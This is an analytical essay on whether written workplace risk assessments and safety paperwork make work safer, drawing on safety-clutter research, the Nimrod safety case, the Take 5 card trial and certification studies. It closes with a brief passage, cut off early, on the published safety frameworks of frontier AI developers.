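Templates also contain knowledge that a firm may not have. A small business has too few accidents to learn much from them. Our baker would notice the steps and the ovens, but she might not think of flour dust, which she has breathed all her working life and which can cause asthma. A trade association's list would include it. The Hull manager might have overlooked the hydrogen that some forklift batteries give off while charging, but she would have seen it in the Leeds template.

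Even the Grenfell case gives a reason to use a good template. The British Standards Institution's guidance on fire risk assessment, PAS 79, includes a model form for reviewing an earlier assessment, which prompts the assessor to list any unfinished actions. The TMO's strategy recorded that the fire brigade had been expecting assessments based on the PAS 79 form, but neither Stokes's form nor Salvus's had such a section. In 2013 a consultant found between 900 and 1,000 outstanding matters from the TMO's fire risk assessments. The section wouldn't have completed any of this work, but it would have required the assessor to ask about it.

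So it matters when the manager uses the template. A manager who walks round the site first can then use it to check for hazards she missed, including ones that have caused accidents elsewhere. If she starts with a template that already contains scores and precautions, she will tend to confirm its entries.

### Why the extra pages stay

In 2018, Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named the wider problem safety clutter, which they define as the procedures, documents, roles and activities that build up in the name of safety without making operational work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues set out the theory in their study of construction, *Safety clutter* (2026). Clutter arises through duplication, generalisation and over-specification. Duplication is when several activities do the same job, like the long method statement and the card that Australian workers fill in because nobody reads the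 statement. Generalisation is when a firm applies a rule outside the setting it was meant for, such as making office staff follow the protocols for high-risk field work. Over-specification is when a simple precaution acquires more and more detail. For example, "Mop after closing" might become a two-page mopping procedure with a signature for each step.

Rae and colleagues attribute the persistence of safety clutter to two causes. Safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and accidents and outside pressure keep giving organisations reasons to add them, while organisations seldom have occasion to review the old ones. Shire, a researcher quoted in *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a page from the safety software company myosh, found that managers in every organisation he studied could add an activity without evidence that it worked but needed strong evidence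 to drop one.

Fear of blame adds to this. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that firms keep old policies because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. That fear is reasonable for an individual manager, because an accident is easier to link to a deleted policy than to the time a supervisor spent filling in forms.

Raheemy and colleagues ran focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 North American sites. They concluded that clutter depends on how people carry out an activity, so the same briefing can be useful at one firm and a waste of time at another. They separate "conditional" clutter, which a firm could fix by redesigning the activity, from "pure" clutter, which has little value however well people do it. One participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms, according to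 AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary by Australia's professional body for safety staff. A safety coordinator described a policy that was "generic and outdated" and no longer matched the work.

On this account, the Leeds manager's use of the template is clutter, though templates themselves are not. The claim that clutter makes work more dangerous has less support. Raheemy and colleagues say that the field needs more evidence before anyone can establish a direct causal link with serious injuries. They argue that a supervisor who is doing paperwork is not checking the controls on dangerous jobs. That is plausible, and the people they watched and interviewed believed it, but people who dislike forms would believe it whether or not it was true.

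### Attempts to remove it

Logan Water, a utility in Queensland, worked with researchers from Griffith University to try taking safety paperwork away from crews in its renewal programme. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* reports that the documents contributed little to the crews' safety, which came from each team's habits and ways of working. Removing clutter improved productivity, workmanship and the teams' communication about safety. These results are encouraging, but they come from highly repetitive, routine work, where experienced crews least need written instructions. They don't show what would happen on a job that a crew had never done before, and better communication doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

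Lim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the consequences of removing practices seen as clutter were still untested. A firm that cuts too freely may remove something that was protecting people, so Raheemy and colleagues want managers to examine each part of an activity before deciding to drop or redesign it. Managers would check whether steps repeat each other, whether the right people take part, and whether anybody reads the output. *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk published by the state regulator WorkSafe Queensland, also urges employers to find out how their safety activities are really used.

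The Leeds warehouse shows why cutting pages is not enough. If the manager deleted 37 entries and kept "Moving vehicles, 2 × 5 = 10", the assessment would be shorter but still generic, and the blind corner would still be there. She would first have to go and watch the forklifts, and then she could safely drop the entry on paper cuts.

Firms also have limited freedom to cut paperwork. Lim and colleagues point out that a contractor gains little by shortening its documents if its clients' auditors still expect exhaustive evidence, or if the main contractor on the site insists on extensive records to protect itself.

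## How approvals and audits reward the document over the search for hazards

An auditor who spends two hours at a warehouse can confirm that its risk assessment is complete, but she is unlikely to see a forklift reverse round a blind corner. If her verdict decides whether the firm keeps a contract, the manager has a stronger reason to improve the document than to make the corner safer.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues that a risk is something that may happen in the future, so nobody can see it or act on it until someone represents it in a map, a register or a checklist. Power (2016) explains in *The artefacts of risk management* that many of these documents have two uses. A surgical checklist reminds the team what to do during the operation, and afterwards it lets hospital managers and investigators judge whether the team complied.

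Power worries about accountability "crowding out" performance. He writes that many studies suggest people in organisations put a lot of effort into managing the risks to themselves and their reputations by "constructing defendable audit trails", and that this may increase the overall risk.

People also tend to overlook risks that their documents don't represent. Power notes that before the financial crisis, banks and regulators thought hard about the solvency of each bank, assuming that sound banks made a sound system. They had much poorer ways of representing how much banks depended on lending to each other, and paid that danger much less attention.

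He doesn't claim that audit always takes over. He accepts that well-designed checklists save patients' and passengers' lives, and he wants researchers to find out how strong the pressure is in each setting.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan, two of the researchers who named safety clutter, distinguish two terms in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is what people in an organisation do mainly to manage safety, such as writing assessments and holding briefings, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is "primarily a performance", which may help to prevent injuries but has other purposes too.

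Rae explained the difference to Australian workplace inspectors in a joint talk, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020). Whether people get hurt, he said, depends on where they are, who is nearby, how they do the task and what tools they have. Safety work can prevent injuries only by affecting one of these, usually through several steps. A written method for roof repairs protects a roofer only if he reads it and then works differently on the roof.

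The two researchers divide safety work into four kinds. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical article on the SafetyRisk website, briefly defines each, although its author thinks the scheme leaves out helping people to tackle risk. The walkway example in the table comes from the invented warehouse with the blind corner, and the others come from Rae's talk.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
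| Physical | Change the workplace | Move the walkway away from the blind corner |
| Administrative | Set up and follow rules and procedures | Compile injury statistics for the management system |
| Social | Affirm that people value safety | Open a meeting with a "safety moment", a short remark or story about safety |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | Write a method statement because an inspector will ask for it |

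One activity can be of more than one kind. Rae's example is the "Take 5", a brief check workers do before starting a job. They may do the check because they think it makes them safer, but they write it down so they can show someone later.

Rae also had some sympathy for the inspectors, because the conditions that matter are local and can change within a day. Even managers at one water business had to phone the supervisor to find out where a roadside crew was working, so no visit could be a surprise. The crew would probably also work differently once the visitor arrived. Inspectors therefore tend to regulate the safety work, which is still there when they come. As an example of where this can lead, Provan described a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

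Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied safety staff at work and found that they concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrated safety work. The staff found it difficult to make physical changes in their organisations, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

The other three kinds may still be useful. Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but that it is very hard to identify which assessment or meeting did so. An organisation that can't trace the benefit of its documents can't show that they are worthless, and its auditors will keep asking for them.

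### Documents that let work start

Suppose a main contractor won't let anyone onto a roof until it receives a risk assessment. At 7:40 the roofing supervisor emails the assessment from his last job, and at 8:00 his crew climbs up. The document allowed work to start even though nobody had checked this roof's brittle skylights.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call such a document an "enabling device", because it lets people begin work that a contract term or other organisational rule would otherwise hold up. They worry that it may also lead people to believe that someone has dealt with the risks. The main contractor assumes that the roofer has checked the skylights, and the roofer assumes that the main contractor would have objected if anything were wrong. The crew could then be in more danger than if there had been no document and someone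 had asked about the roof.

They describe four effects of documents that have become mostly symbolic. The contents become speculation, as when a roofer writes about a roof he hasn't seen. Assumptions seem more real because they are written down. People can feel that they have solved a problem without solving it. And managers begin to manage the document instead of the hazard, following up late assessments while skylights stay uncovered. Together these effects produce decoupling, a gap between what an organisation's documents say and what its people do.

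This argument is theoretical, so it shows how a document could do harm but not how often one does. A rule that holds up work can also be valuable. If the main contractor rejects the roofer's email because it doesn't mention the skylights, the crew will wait on the ground until someone has covered them. Much therefore depends on whether the person who receives the documents ever rejects one.

### What an approval is worth

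The probative value of an assessment is how far its result should change a reader's belief that something is safe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term also covers assessments that people carry out properly and with great effort but that could hardly have changed anyone's mind.

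They give no figures, but an example with invented ones shows the effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are safe, so the probability that a given system is safe is 0.90 before any assessment. One assessor reports "safe" 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the system is safe. He passes 882 of the safe systems and 98 of the unsafe ones. Since 882 of his 980 passes are for safe systems, the probability that a system he passes is safe is still 0.90, and his reports should not change anyone's belief.

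A second assessor also passes 98 per cent of the safe systems, but only 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a system she has passed is safe:

(0.98 × 0.90) / (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.882 / 0.922 ≈ 0.96

The rise from 0.90 to 0.96 means that the probability that the system is unsafe has fallen from 10 per cent to just over 4 per cent. The two assessors differ more in the systems they fail. She fails 78, of which 60 are unsafe, so a system she fails has only a 23 per cent chance of being safe. He fails 20, of which 18 are safe, so the probability that a system is safe stays at 0.90 even when he fails it.

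Both assessors issue the same kind of certificate, so a reader who mistakes the more lenient assessor's for the stricter one's will underestimate the danger by more than half. The stricter assessor fails almost four times as many systems, which gives a firm that only wants a certificate a reason to hire the more lenient one. The managers of Grenfell Tower chose an assessor partly because he was willing to argue their side against the fire brigade.

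Several organisations can also approve a safety analysis without adding much evidence. Rae and Alexander give the example of the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 airliner. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, documented a single test, in which it drove a nail through one cell, and concluded that a short circuit in that cell would not spread to the others. Its customer Thales relied on this conclusion when it calculated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Boeing reviewed the analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, reviewed Boeing's. In January 2013, within the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours, two batteries failed and vented smoke.

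Each company's work depended on the previous company's, so the later approvals added little evidence beyond the nail test. If four independent reviewers, each as good as the second assessor, had all passed the battery, the probability that it was safe would have risen from 0.90 to above 0.99.

Audits can miss hazards because auditors are looking for something else. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for insulation in private homes. Four installers died within about a year, two of them electrocuted while stapling foil. In the programme's first phase, auditors inspected less than one per cent of the installations, and because they were mainly looking for fraud, they gave priority to checking paperwork. Industry representatives had told officials about deaths in New Zealand from installing foil insulation, but after a series of risk workshops the project's risk register left out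 training and workplace safety. Officials still told the minister that they had a "comprehensive risk assessment".

Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented disasters and worked backwards from them, so they can't say how common probative blindness is. They offer their explanations as hypotheses. They treat probative blindness as a fault in how particular people carry out an assessment at a particular time, which can happen with any technique. This view is compatible with Löfstedt's defence of the duty to assess.

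### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, *Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017).

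The manufacturer, BAE Systems, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the exact source of the fuel, but most of Haddon-Cave's criticism is about work that BAE and others had finished before the fire.

Regulations of September 2002 required every military aircraft to have a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It was meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrods had been flying for about thirty years, so their safety case had to be written in retrospect. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

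BAE Systems wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third, finishing in 2005. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the Review's executive summary, which the training firm Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, it still gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task.

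Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the Ministry accepted the work with little challenge, and that neither the Ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions". One such question would have been how many hazards remained open, but an approver who only wanted to know whether the reports had arrived had no need to ask it.

One of the hazards that BAE left open was H73, a fire where fuel could leak near the hot pipe. George Baber, the officer who led the project team, told the inquest that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable". He accepted that the grade should have been higher, which would have required further action, Army Technology reported. The safety case therefore listed the danger that probably destroyed XV230 but gave false reassurance about it.

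Better evidence was available. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design features, introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989: the hot pipe itself, an extension of the hot-air system, and the equipment for refuelling in flight. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. He thought this should have been a "wake up call". He also criticised the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. Either would have provided evidence for checking the safety case's use of the word "improbable".

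Rae and Alexander quote the Review's explanation that the people who wrote the safety case "embarked on the process believing the Nimrod type was safe". They expected it to confirm a belief they had formed from thirty years of flying. At Grenfell, by contrast, the fire risk assessor warned his client that his documents could be used against it. Even when nobody fears a lawsuit, a shared expectation of good news and the expense of bad news are enough to produce an assessment that can't find hazards.

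Paperwork was only part of the problem. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry. The logistics organisation responsible for the Nimrod had to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Baber and a colleague gave the safety case less attention than it needed because they were preoccupied with savings. The Ministry had also let full airworthiness audits die out. An audit by engineers who examined the aircraft might well have helped, so the loss of these audits is a reason not to blame audits in general. In his later speech, Haddon-Cave criticised audits that covered only the process of producing a safety case.

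The same chapter describes a document that did come from a search for hazards. In 1998 a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reviewed the Nimrod fleet and warned that too few people, with declining experience, were trying to keep old aircraft flying. The problem was real, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus", whereas BAE's unfinished work was accepted.

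Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would look for danger. Rae and Alexander think the new name would cause confusion but agree with the intention behind it. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he also wanted the documents to be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". Home-grown documents would make it harder to outsource the thinking. The military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, kept safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on the pitfalls that Nimrod exposed.

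### What records are good for

The regulator had reasons to keep them. An aircraft can outlast the careers of everyone who designed it. In its guidance on safety management, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that written records of safety decisions make up for high staff turnover and large organisations' trouble with corporate memory. Someone who joined the Nimrod team in 2004 could not have known why engineers had put a hot pipe near fuel in 1969 unless those engineers had written down their reasons.

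Records preserve mistakes too. Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, NASA relied on a review from the previous mission, which had concluded that falling insulation foam was not a danger. That review relied on a hazard report from an earlier flight, which Rae and Alexander describe as little more than a line in a log. Each review repeated the conclusion without the evidence, until foam damaged Columbia's wing and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. A record preserves knowledge only if it includes the reasons for a decision and its next reader is willing to check whether they still hold.

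Writing a judgement down also lets other people challenge it. A colleague can question the word "improbable" on a page more easily than an engineer's unwritten feeling that the aircraft is sound. But the colleague needs the knowledge to see the mistake, time to read the page, and the power to stop the work. QinetiQ was supposed to provide that challenge on the Nimrod. An independent adviser who doesn't challenge the document makes things worse, because the customer then has another name to rely on.

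Records also help to establish who was responsible. The Review named ten people, five at the Ministry, three at BAE and two at QinetiQ, as the Polish defence magazine Altair reported. Naming them would have been much harder without a paper trail, and the families had good reason to want it done. But this comes after the deaths, and someone who expects an investigator to read her assessment one day may take more care over how it will look than over what she might find. It is more useful to record responsibility before an accident, by naming the person who must move the walkway and the date by which she must do it.

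Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, points out that operators of offshore oil installations draw up a safety case at the design stage and use its hazard analysis to modify the design. At that stage they can move a dangerous pipe by changing a drawing. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would have had to ask for changes to a fleet that was already flying missions, at a time when the Ministry was trying to save money.

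Zotov adds that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea but have stopped since operators had to produce safety cases. This is encouraging, but equipment and working practices will also have changed over those years, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safety cases. More than a decade after the Nimrod Review, Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, was still asking which research methods could show whether safety cases meet the needs they are meant to serve.

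## What field studies show about whether written assessments make work safer

To learn whether written assessments make work safer, researchers have to compare sites that use them with sites that don't, or watch what happens when a site starts or stops using them. An inquiry into a disaster starts with an assessment that failed, so it can't show how many others worked. Researchers might measure whether people find more hazards, whether they work differently, or whether fewer of them get hurt. Improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee improvement on the others, since a crew can write down a hazard and carry on as before.

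### Taking the cards away

The most direct test is *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022), which studied the "Take 5", a written pre-task check, on an Australian infrastructure project. The project had about 80 workers from several contractors, with 30 to 40 on site each day. Each worker had a booklet of cards. Each card had 11 boxes to tick on the front, covering matters such as safe access, and six empty rows on the back for hazards and precautions.

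A researcher visited three times a week for three months to watch how the crews normally used the cards. Site managers then introduced a two-week period in which workers agreed to fill in at least three cards a day, with reminders and a reward for the whole site if everyone complied. After that, the managers made the cards optional, banned them, and made them optional again.

| Phase, in order | Cards completed |
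|---|---|
| Usual policy | About 100 a month |
| At least three per worker per day | 101 a day |
| Optional | 8.7 a day |
| Banned | None reported |
| Optional again | 11.0 a day |

A card can improve the plan for a job only if the worker fills it in after seeing the site and before starting. Most workers filled in their cards before seeing the site, often several at a time. One showed the researcher a booklet he had already completed, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. Sometimes one person filled in cards for the whole crew. Workers often listed precautions they didn't take and left out others they did take.

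In the whole project, the researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card. They did see people change plans after looking at the site or after a comment from a colleague or supervisor, so they could evidently recognise such changes.

They also counted signs of alertness, such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague, and found no difference between the phases. But they sorted the counts into five bands, and the top band covered anything seen more than 50 times, so a rise from 60 to 120 would not show. Some of the signs, such as calling a colleague "mate", also have little to do with spotting hazards. The counts make a large effect on alertness unlikely, but the cards could have had a small one.

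Workers had a clearer reason for using the cards, which was to avoid blame if something went wrong. During the ban, a crew about to do a risky and unfamiliar job filled them in anyway for this reason. On another day, heavy pipes fell off a crane while the same crew was working, and site management afterwards told them to complete a card to protect themselves. In a separate trial with fewer written permits, the defensive writing moved to the cards. Site managers told workers to put more effort into their cards, since there would be no permit to cover them after an accident.

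Accident investigators do look at the cards, and workers told the researchers that it was common to update a card or write a new one after an accident. Some had also altered the scene to make it look as if more precautions had been in place. No worker described changing a worksite to match a card in any other situation.

Hardly anyone thought the cards helped them personally. Experienced workers said that novices benefited, but novices saw the cards as something others expected of them. People doing ordinary jobs thought the cards would suit riskier work, such as entering confined spaces, but people doing that work disagreed. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect, which helps explain how a practice can keep general support when hardly anyone finds it useful in their own work.

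They conclude emphatically that Take 5 does not improve safety, which goes further than their evidence. They did not measure injuries, had too few novices to test whether the cards teach anything, and ran the trial on one project. They were also not neutral. Rae had helped to coin the term "safety clutter", and the Logan Water Infrastructure Alliance, their partner in research on reducing it, paid for the study and had a say in the choice of site and questions. But the site's managers believed in the cards, the workers had agreed to use them properly and a researcher was watching, so the cards had a better chance of working there than on most sites. Crews still filled them in in batches, so I expect the cards to do little elsewhere.

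The result has limited bearing on the British duty to assess risk. A Take 5 uses the same form for every task, and one subcontractor on the project said it met no specific legal requirement but served as general evidence of diligence. Löfstedt could accept all the findings and still defend an employer's duty to examine the hazards of its own work.

### Method statements and low-yield programmes

There is less evidence on safe work method statements, the longer documents that Australian builders must write for high-risk work. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Safe Work Method Statements* (2014) quotes the researcher Paul Breslin, who had estimated the system's cost the year before. He reported industry stakeholders' claims that the system had "basically outlived its usefulness", and criticism that statements meant to be easy to use were often too large and complex to be practical. The Australian interviews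 include similar complaints about 60-page statements, but both sources report opinions, and neither compared injuries on sites with long and short statements.

A broader ranking appears in a literature review by Dekker and Pitzer (2015), *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, which asks why injury rates in many industries have stopped falling. They cite work by Hallowell and Gambatese on how much different safety programmes achieve:

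| Return | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Low | Safety orientations, written safety policies, record-keeping, incident investigations, emergency planning |
| Middling | Job hazard analyses, worksite inspections, safety meetings |
| High | Support from senior managers, choosing and managing subcontractors, involving employees |

The job hazard analysis, which examines the dangers of a particular task, is the item closest to a workplace risk assessment, and it ranked in the middle. The ranking is therefore stronger evidence against keeping records than against assessing risk. Dekker and Pitzer give the order but not the size of the gaps, and some items may rank low because of the measure used. An emergency plan, for example, is useful only once something has gone wrong, so it would rank low on almost any measure of everyday injuries.

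The literature review's explanation for the stalled progress is that paperwork can become a substitute for assessing risk. It cites BP, which warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes", two years before the Macondo blowout killed 11 people. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a review of existing studies can't test it.

### After the regulations of the 1990s

Löfstedt summarises evaluations of several of the European rules that Britain brought in alongside the duty to assess risk. The evaluation of the work equipment rules suggested that they had improved working practices without raising significant financial concerns. Employers generally received the manual handling rules well, and one organisation reported that its compliance measures had cut sickness absence by 6 per cent and halved time lost to accidents.

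The second case is encouraging because risk assessment is a main requirement of the manual handling rules. But it covers only one organisation, and organisations with poor results seldom volunteer as case studies. The measures presumably caused the improvement, and the assessment could have helped only by showing where to apply them.

Employers' approval is a poor guide to whether a rule makes anyone safer. Over 60 per cent of employers found the rules on computer screens relevant to their daily work, but Löfstedt reports that extensive research had found no evidence that screens cause disease or permanent eye damage. He also says that many people who wrote to him thought the Management Regulations had significantly improved health and safety. That is opinion too, although some of it came from employers who had to pay for compliance.

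Employers can also improve their practice without understanding the law. The evaluation of the Work at Height Regulations 2005 found that many employers changed how they managed such work after the regulations and some provided new equipment. Yet few managers could correctly define working at height, and very few understood the requirements.

Deaths at work fell nationally from 651 in 1974 to 171 in 2010/11. The 1974 Act deserves some of the credit, but the explicit duty to assess risk came almost twenty years later, so it can't explain the whole fall. HSE research attributed about half of the fall in the non-fatal injury rate since 1986 to changes in people's occupations. For fatal incidents, it attributed only 24 per cent of the previous decade's fall to the shift from heavy industry to services. The rest of that fall would have to come from better machinery, regulation and many other causes.

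### Certified safety systems

The strongest evidence against the critics concerns OHSAS 18001, a voluntary health and safety management standard that was the basis for the current one, ISO 45001. An outside body certifies that a workplace has the required processes and procedures, but the workplace doesn't have to reach any particular injury rate. If procedures and their paperwork achieved nothing, certification should not reduce injuries.

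Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces. They found that certified workplaces tended to be safer, partly because safer ones chose certification. LRQA's *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast from a certification company, gives more detail from an earlier version of the study, which used records of just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies. In that version, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21 per cent lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years.

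A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore count safety that was already there as an effect of certification. To avoid this, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group records 50 cases in the year before certification, and that afterwards the certified group records 36 and the uncertified group 45. The certified group's cases have fallen by 28 per cent, but some of that would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between 45 and 36, which is 9 fewer cases, or 20 per cent.

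In the real data, Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated a 20 per cent reduction, and a 24 per cent reduction in cases where the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties. Martin Cottam, who chairs the international committee responsible for ISO 45001, said on the podcast that the earlier version found some reduction in the most severe cases, but that the estimate was imprecise. Cottam and LRQA both have an interest in certification, but his main figure agrees with the published paper.

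Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A company may appoint a more determined safety manager in the same year it applies for the certificate, and that manager would have cut injuries without it. The same doubt applies to *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), which studied 211 US-listed manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved more after certification than would have been expected without it. Customers who insist on a certificate could explain the extra sales, but so could new managers who were improving everything at once.

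Firms may also seek certification because they have a safety problem. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms that chose certification had worse incident rates than other firms. Such firms may well improve afterwards even if the standard has no effect, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one.

Even if the full 20 per cent reduction is real, it is the effect of a package of measures, and written assessments are only one of them. Cottam accepts that the study doesn't explain how certification changes the way people work. Still, a reduction of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that formal safety management is merely for show.

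### Workers who can ask for changes

Löfstedt cites a study in which workplaces with safety representatives and joint committees of managers and workers recorded up to 50 per cent fewer injuries than workplaces with no means of consultation. The 50 per cent figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and the average difference may have been much smaller. The workplaces probably differed in other ways too. Many small firms have no formal arrangements for consultation, and small firms tend to have more accidents anyway, so some of the gap may come from size. But workers in dangerous plants have more reason to want a representative, which would make representatives look less effective than they are.

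A British pilot in 2003 sent roving safety advisers into small businesses and found evidence that both employers and employees could benefit. Löfstedt decided against extending it because of the likely cost and the risk that another layer of advice would encourage excessive precaution.

Workers in the Take 5 trial each filled in a card several times a day, but a manager read the cards only on an occasional walk round the site, when choosing the month's best card for a prize, or after an accident. A committee member who asks for a mirror at a blind corner can ask again next month why it isn't there, but filling in a card gives a worker no such influence. I suspect this explains most of the difference between the trial's results and the evidence for involving workers.

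### Why injuries are a poor measure

Injuries are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare to use in a small study. On Löfstedt's figure, a small business has one accident every fourteen years, or 0.071 a year. Suppose a better kind of assessment cut this by 20 per cent, to 0.057. The usual formula gives the number of firms that researchers would need in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year:

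7.84 × (0.071 + 0.057) / (0.071 − 0.057)² ≈ 4,900, using unrounded rates

The figure of 7.84 comes from that 80 per cent chance and the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 4,900 firms in each group, researchers would expect 350 accidents in one group and 280 in the other. A study of a single building site can't reach that scale.

Many injuries also go unrecorded. HSE estimated that employers reported only about half of the non-fatal injuries the law required them to, and firms that do report are more likely to be inspected. Suppose a firm has ten injuries a year and reports five. It then brings in a system that makes staff more willing to speak up, after which it has eight injuries a year and reports seven. Its reported injuries have risen by 40 per cent even though its actual injuries have fallen by 20 per cent.

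Dekker and Pitzer give the example of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, where lower rates of reported incidents went with higher rates of death (a correlation of −0.82). A death is much harder to conceal than a sprained wrist, so under-reporting is one plausible explanation. Another is that the work became less deadly over those fifteen years while people became more willing to report small accidents.

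Researchers have seldom tried to overcome these difficulties. Löfstedt cites an earlier review of evidence on HSE's work, which found few sound studies measuring the effect of regulation. Most did not follow workplaces over time, and few allowed for other influences such as the state of the economy. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) reports that systematic reviews in safety science find many publications on any safety theory but very few evaluations of whether it works, most of them poor. According to the paper, the field lacks "an empirical basis on which to prefer any way of managing safety" over another.

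If Rae and colleagues are right, critics of safety paperwork have no better basis for wanting less of it than its supporters have for wanting more. Rae and colleagues want researchers to watch ordinary work instead of studying accidents, which are unusual by definition, and the Take 5 trial did that two years later. Much of the research critical of safety paperwork comes from Rae and a small circle of colleagues, so it would be useful for researchers with different expectations to repeat it.

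### What a decisive trial would look like

These studies support the claim that some kinds of safety document do little for safety, and the generic pre-task card is the best example. Very long method statements may be another, but so far the only evidence comes from people who dislike them. The studies don't support the broader claim that safety documents are useless, and the research on certification counts against it. The evidence on representatives and the high rank of employee involvement fit the idea that an assessment's value depends on who takes part, but none of the studies compared the same assessment with and without the workers.

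A trial could do that by dividing 200 small warehouses at random into five groups of 40. In two groups the manager would assess the risks alone, and in two others she would assess them with the forklift drivers and packers. Within each pair, one group would fill in a full template and the other would write a single page of significant findings. All four groups would spend the same number of hours on the assessment. The fifth group would carry on as before. A British trial could compare long records with short ones, but only the smallest firms could lawfully go without a written record.

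Before the trial, an experienced inspector who didn't know which group each warehouse was in would list its serious hazards. The inspector would return six months later to see which of those hazards now had working precautions. If each of the 40 warehouses in a group had ten serious hazards, the inspector would have 400 to follow in that group, while the same warehouses might have three accidents in a year. The researchers could also collect injury figures from hospitals or insurers, which depend less on the employer's willingness to report, but these probably wouldn't give a clear answer.

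If warehouses where the manager worked with the staff dealt with more hazards, however long or short the record, that would support the participation claim. If the template led managers to dangers that neither they nor their staff had thought of, the trade associations that publish templates would have a good reply to their critics. If the four groups did no better than the fifth, the case for formal assessment in small firms would be considerably weaker.

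Insurers would have to agree beforehand not to penalise a firm for a one-page record. Otherwise the managers with the short form would probably write the rest somewhere else, as the Australian crews did during the ban.

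## Who frontier AI risk documents are written for

The readers of a British employer's risk assessment are usually just a manager, perhaps an inspector, and a solicitor if someone gets hurt. Frontier AI developers publish much of theirs online, where customers, journalists, rival firms and regulators can read it. In November 2026, lawyers suing the developers also began quoting the companies' statements about risk in court papers. Someone who expects these readers has different reasons to be cautious than the baker, who worried mainly about an injury claim.

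### The three kinds of document

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. All twelve described safeguards for released models, accountability arrangements and how they would update the policy. Nine defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

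Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, compared the documents of several developers and found that Anthropic had moved from fixed safety levels towards written arguments that its models are safe. Written arguments give a developer more room to explain its reasoning and to persuade readers.

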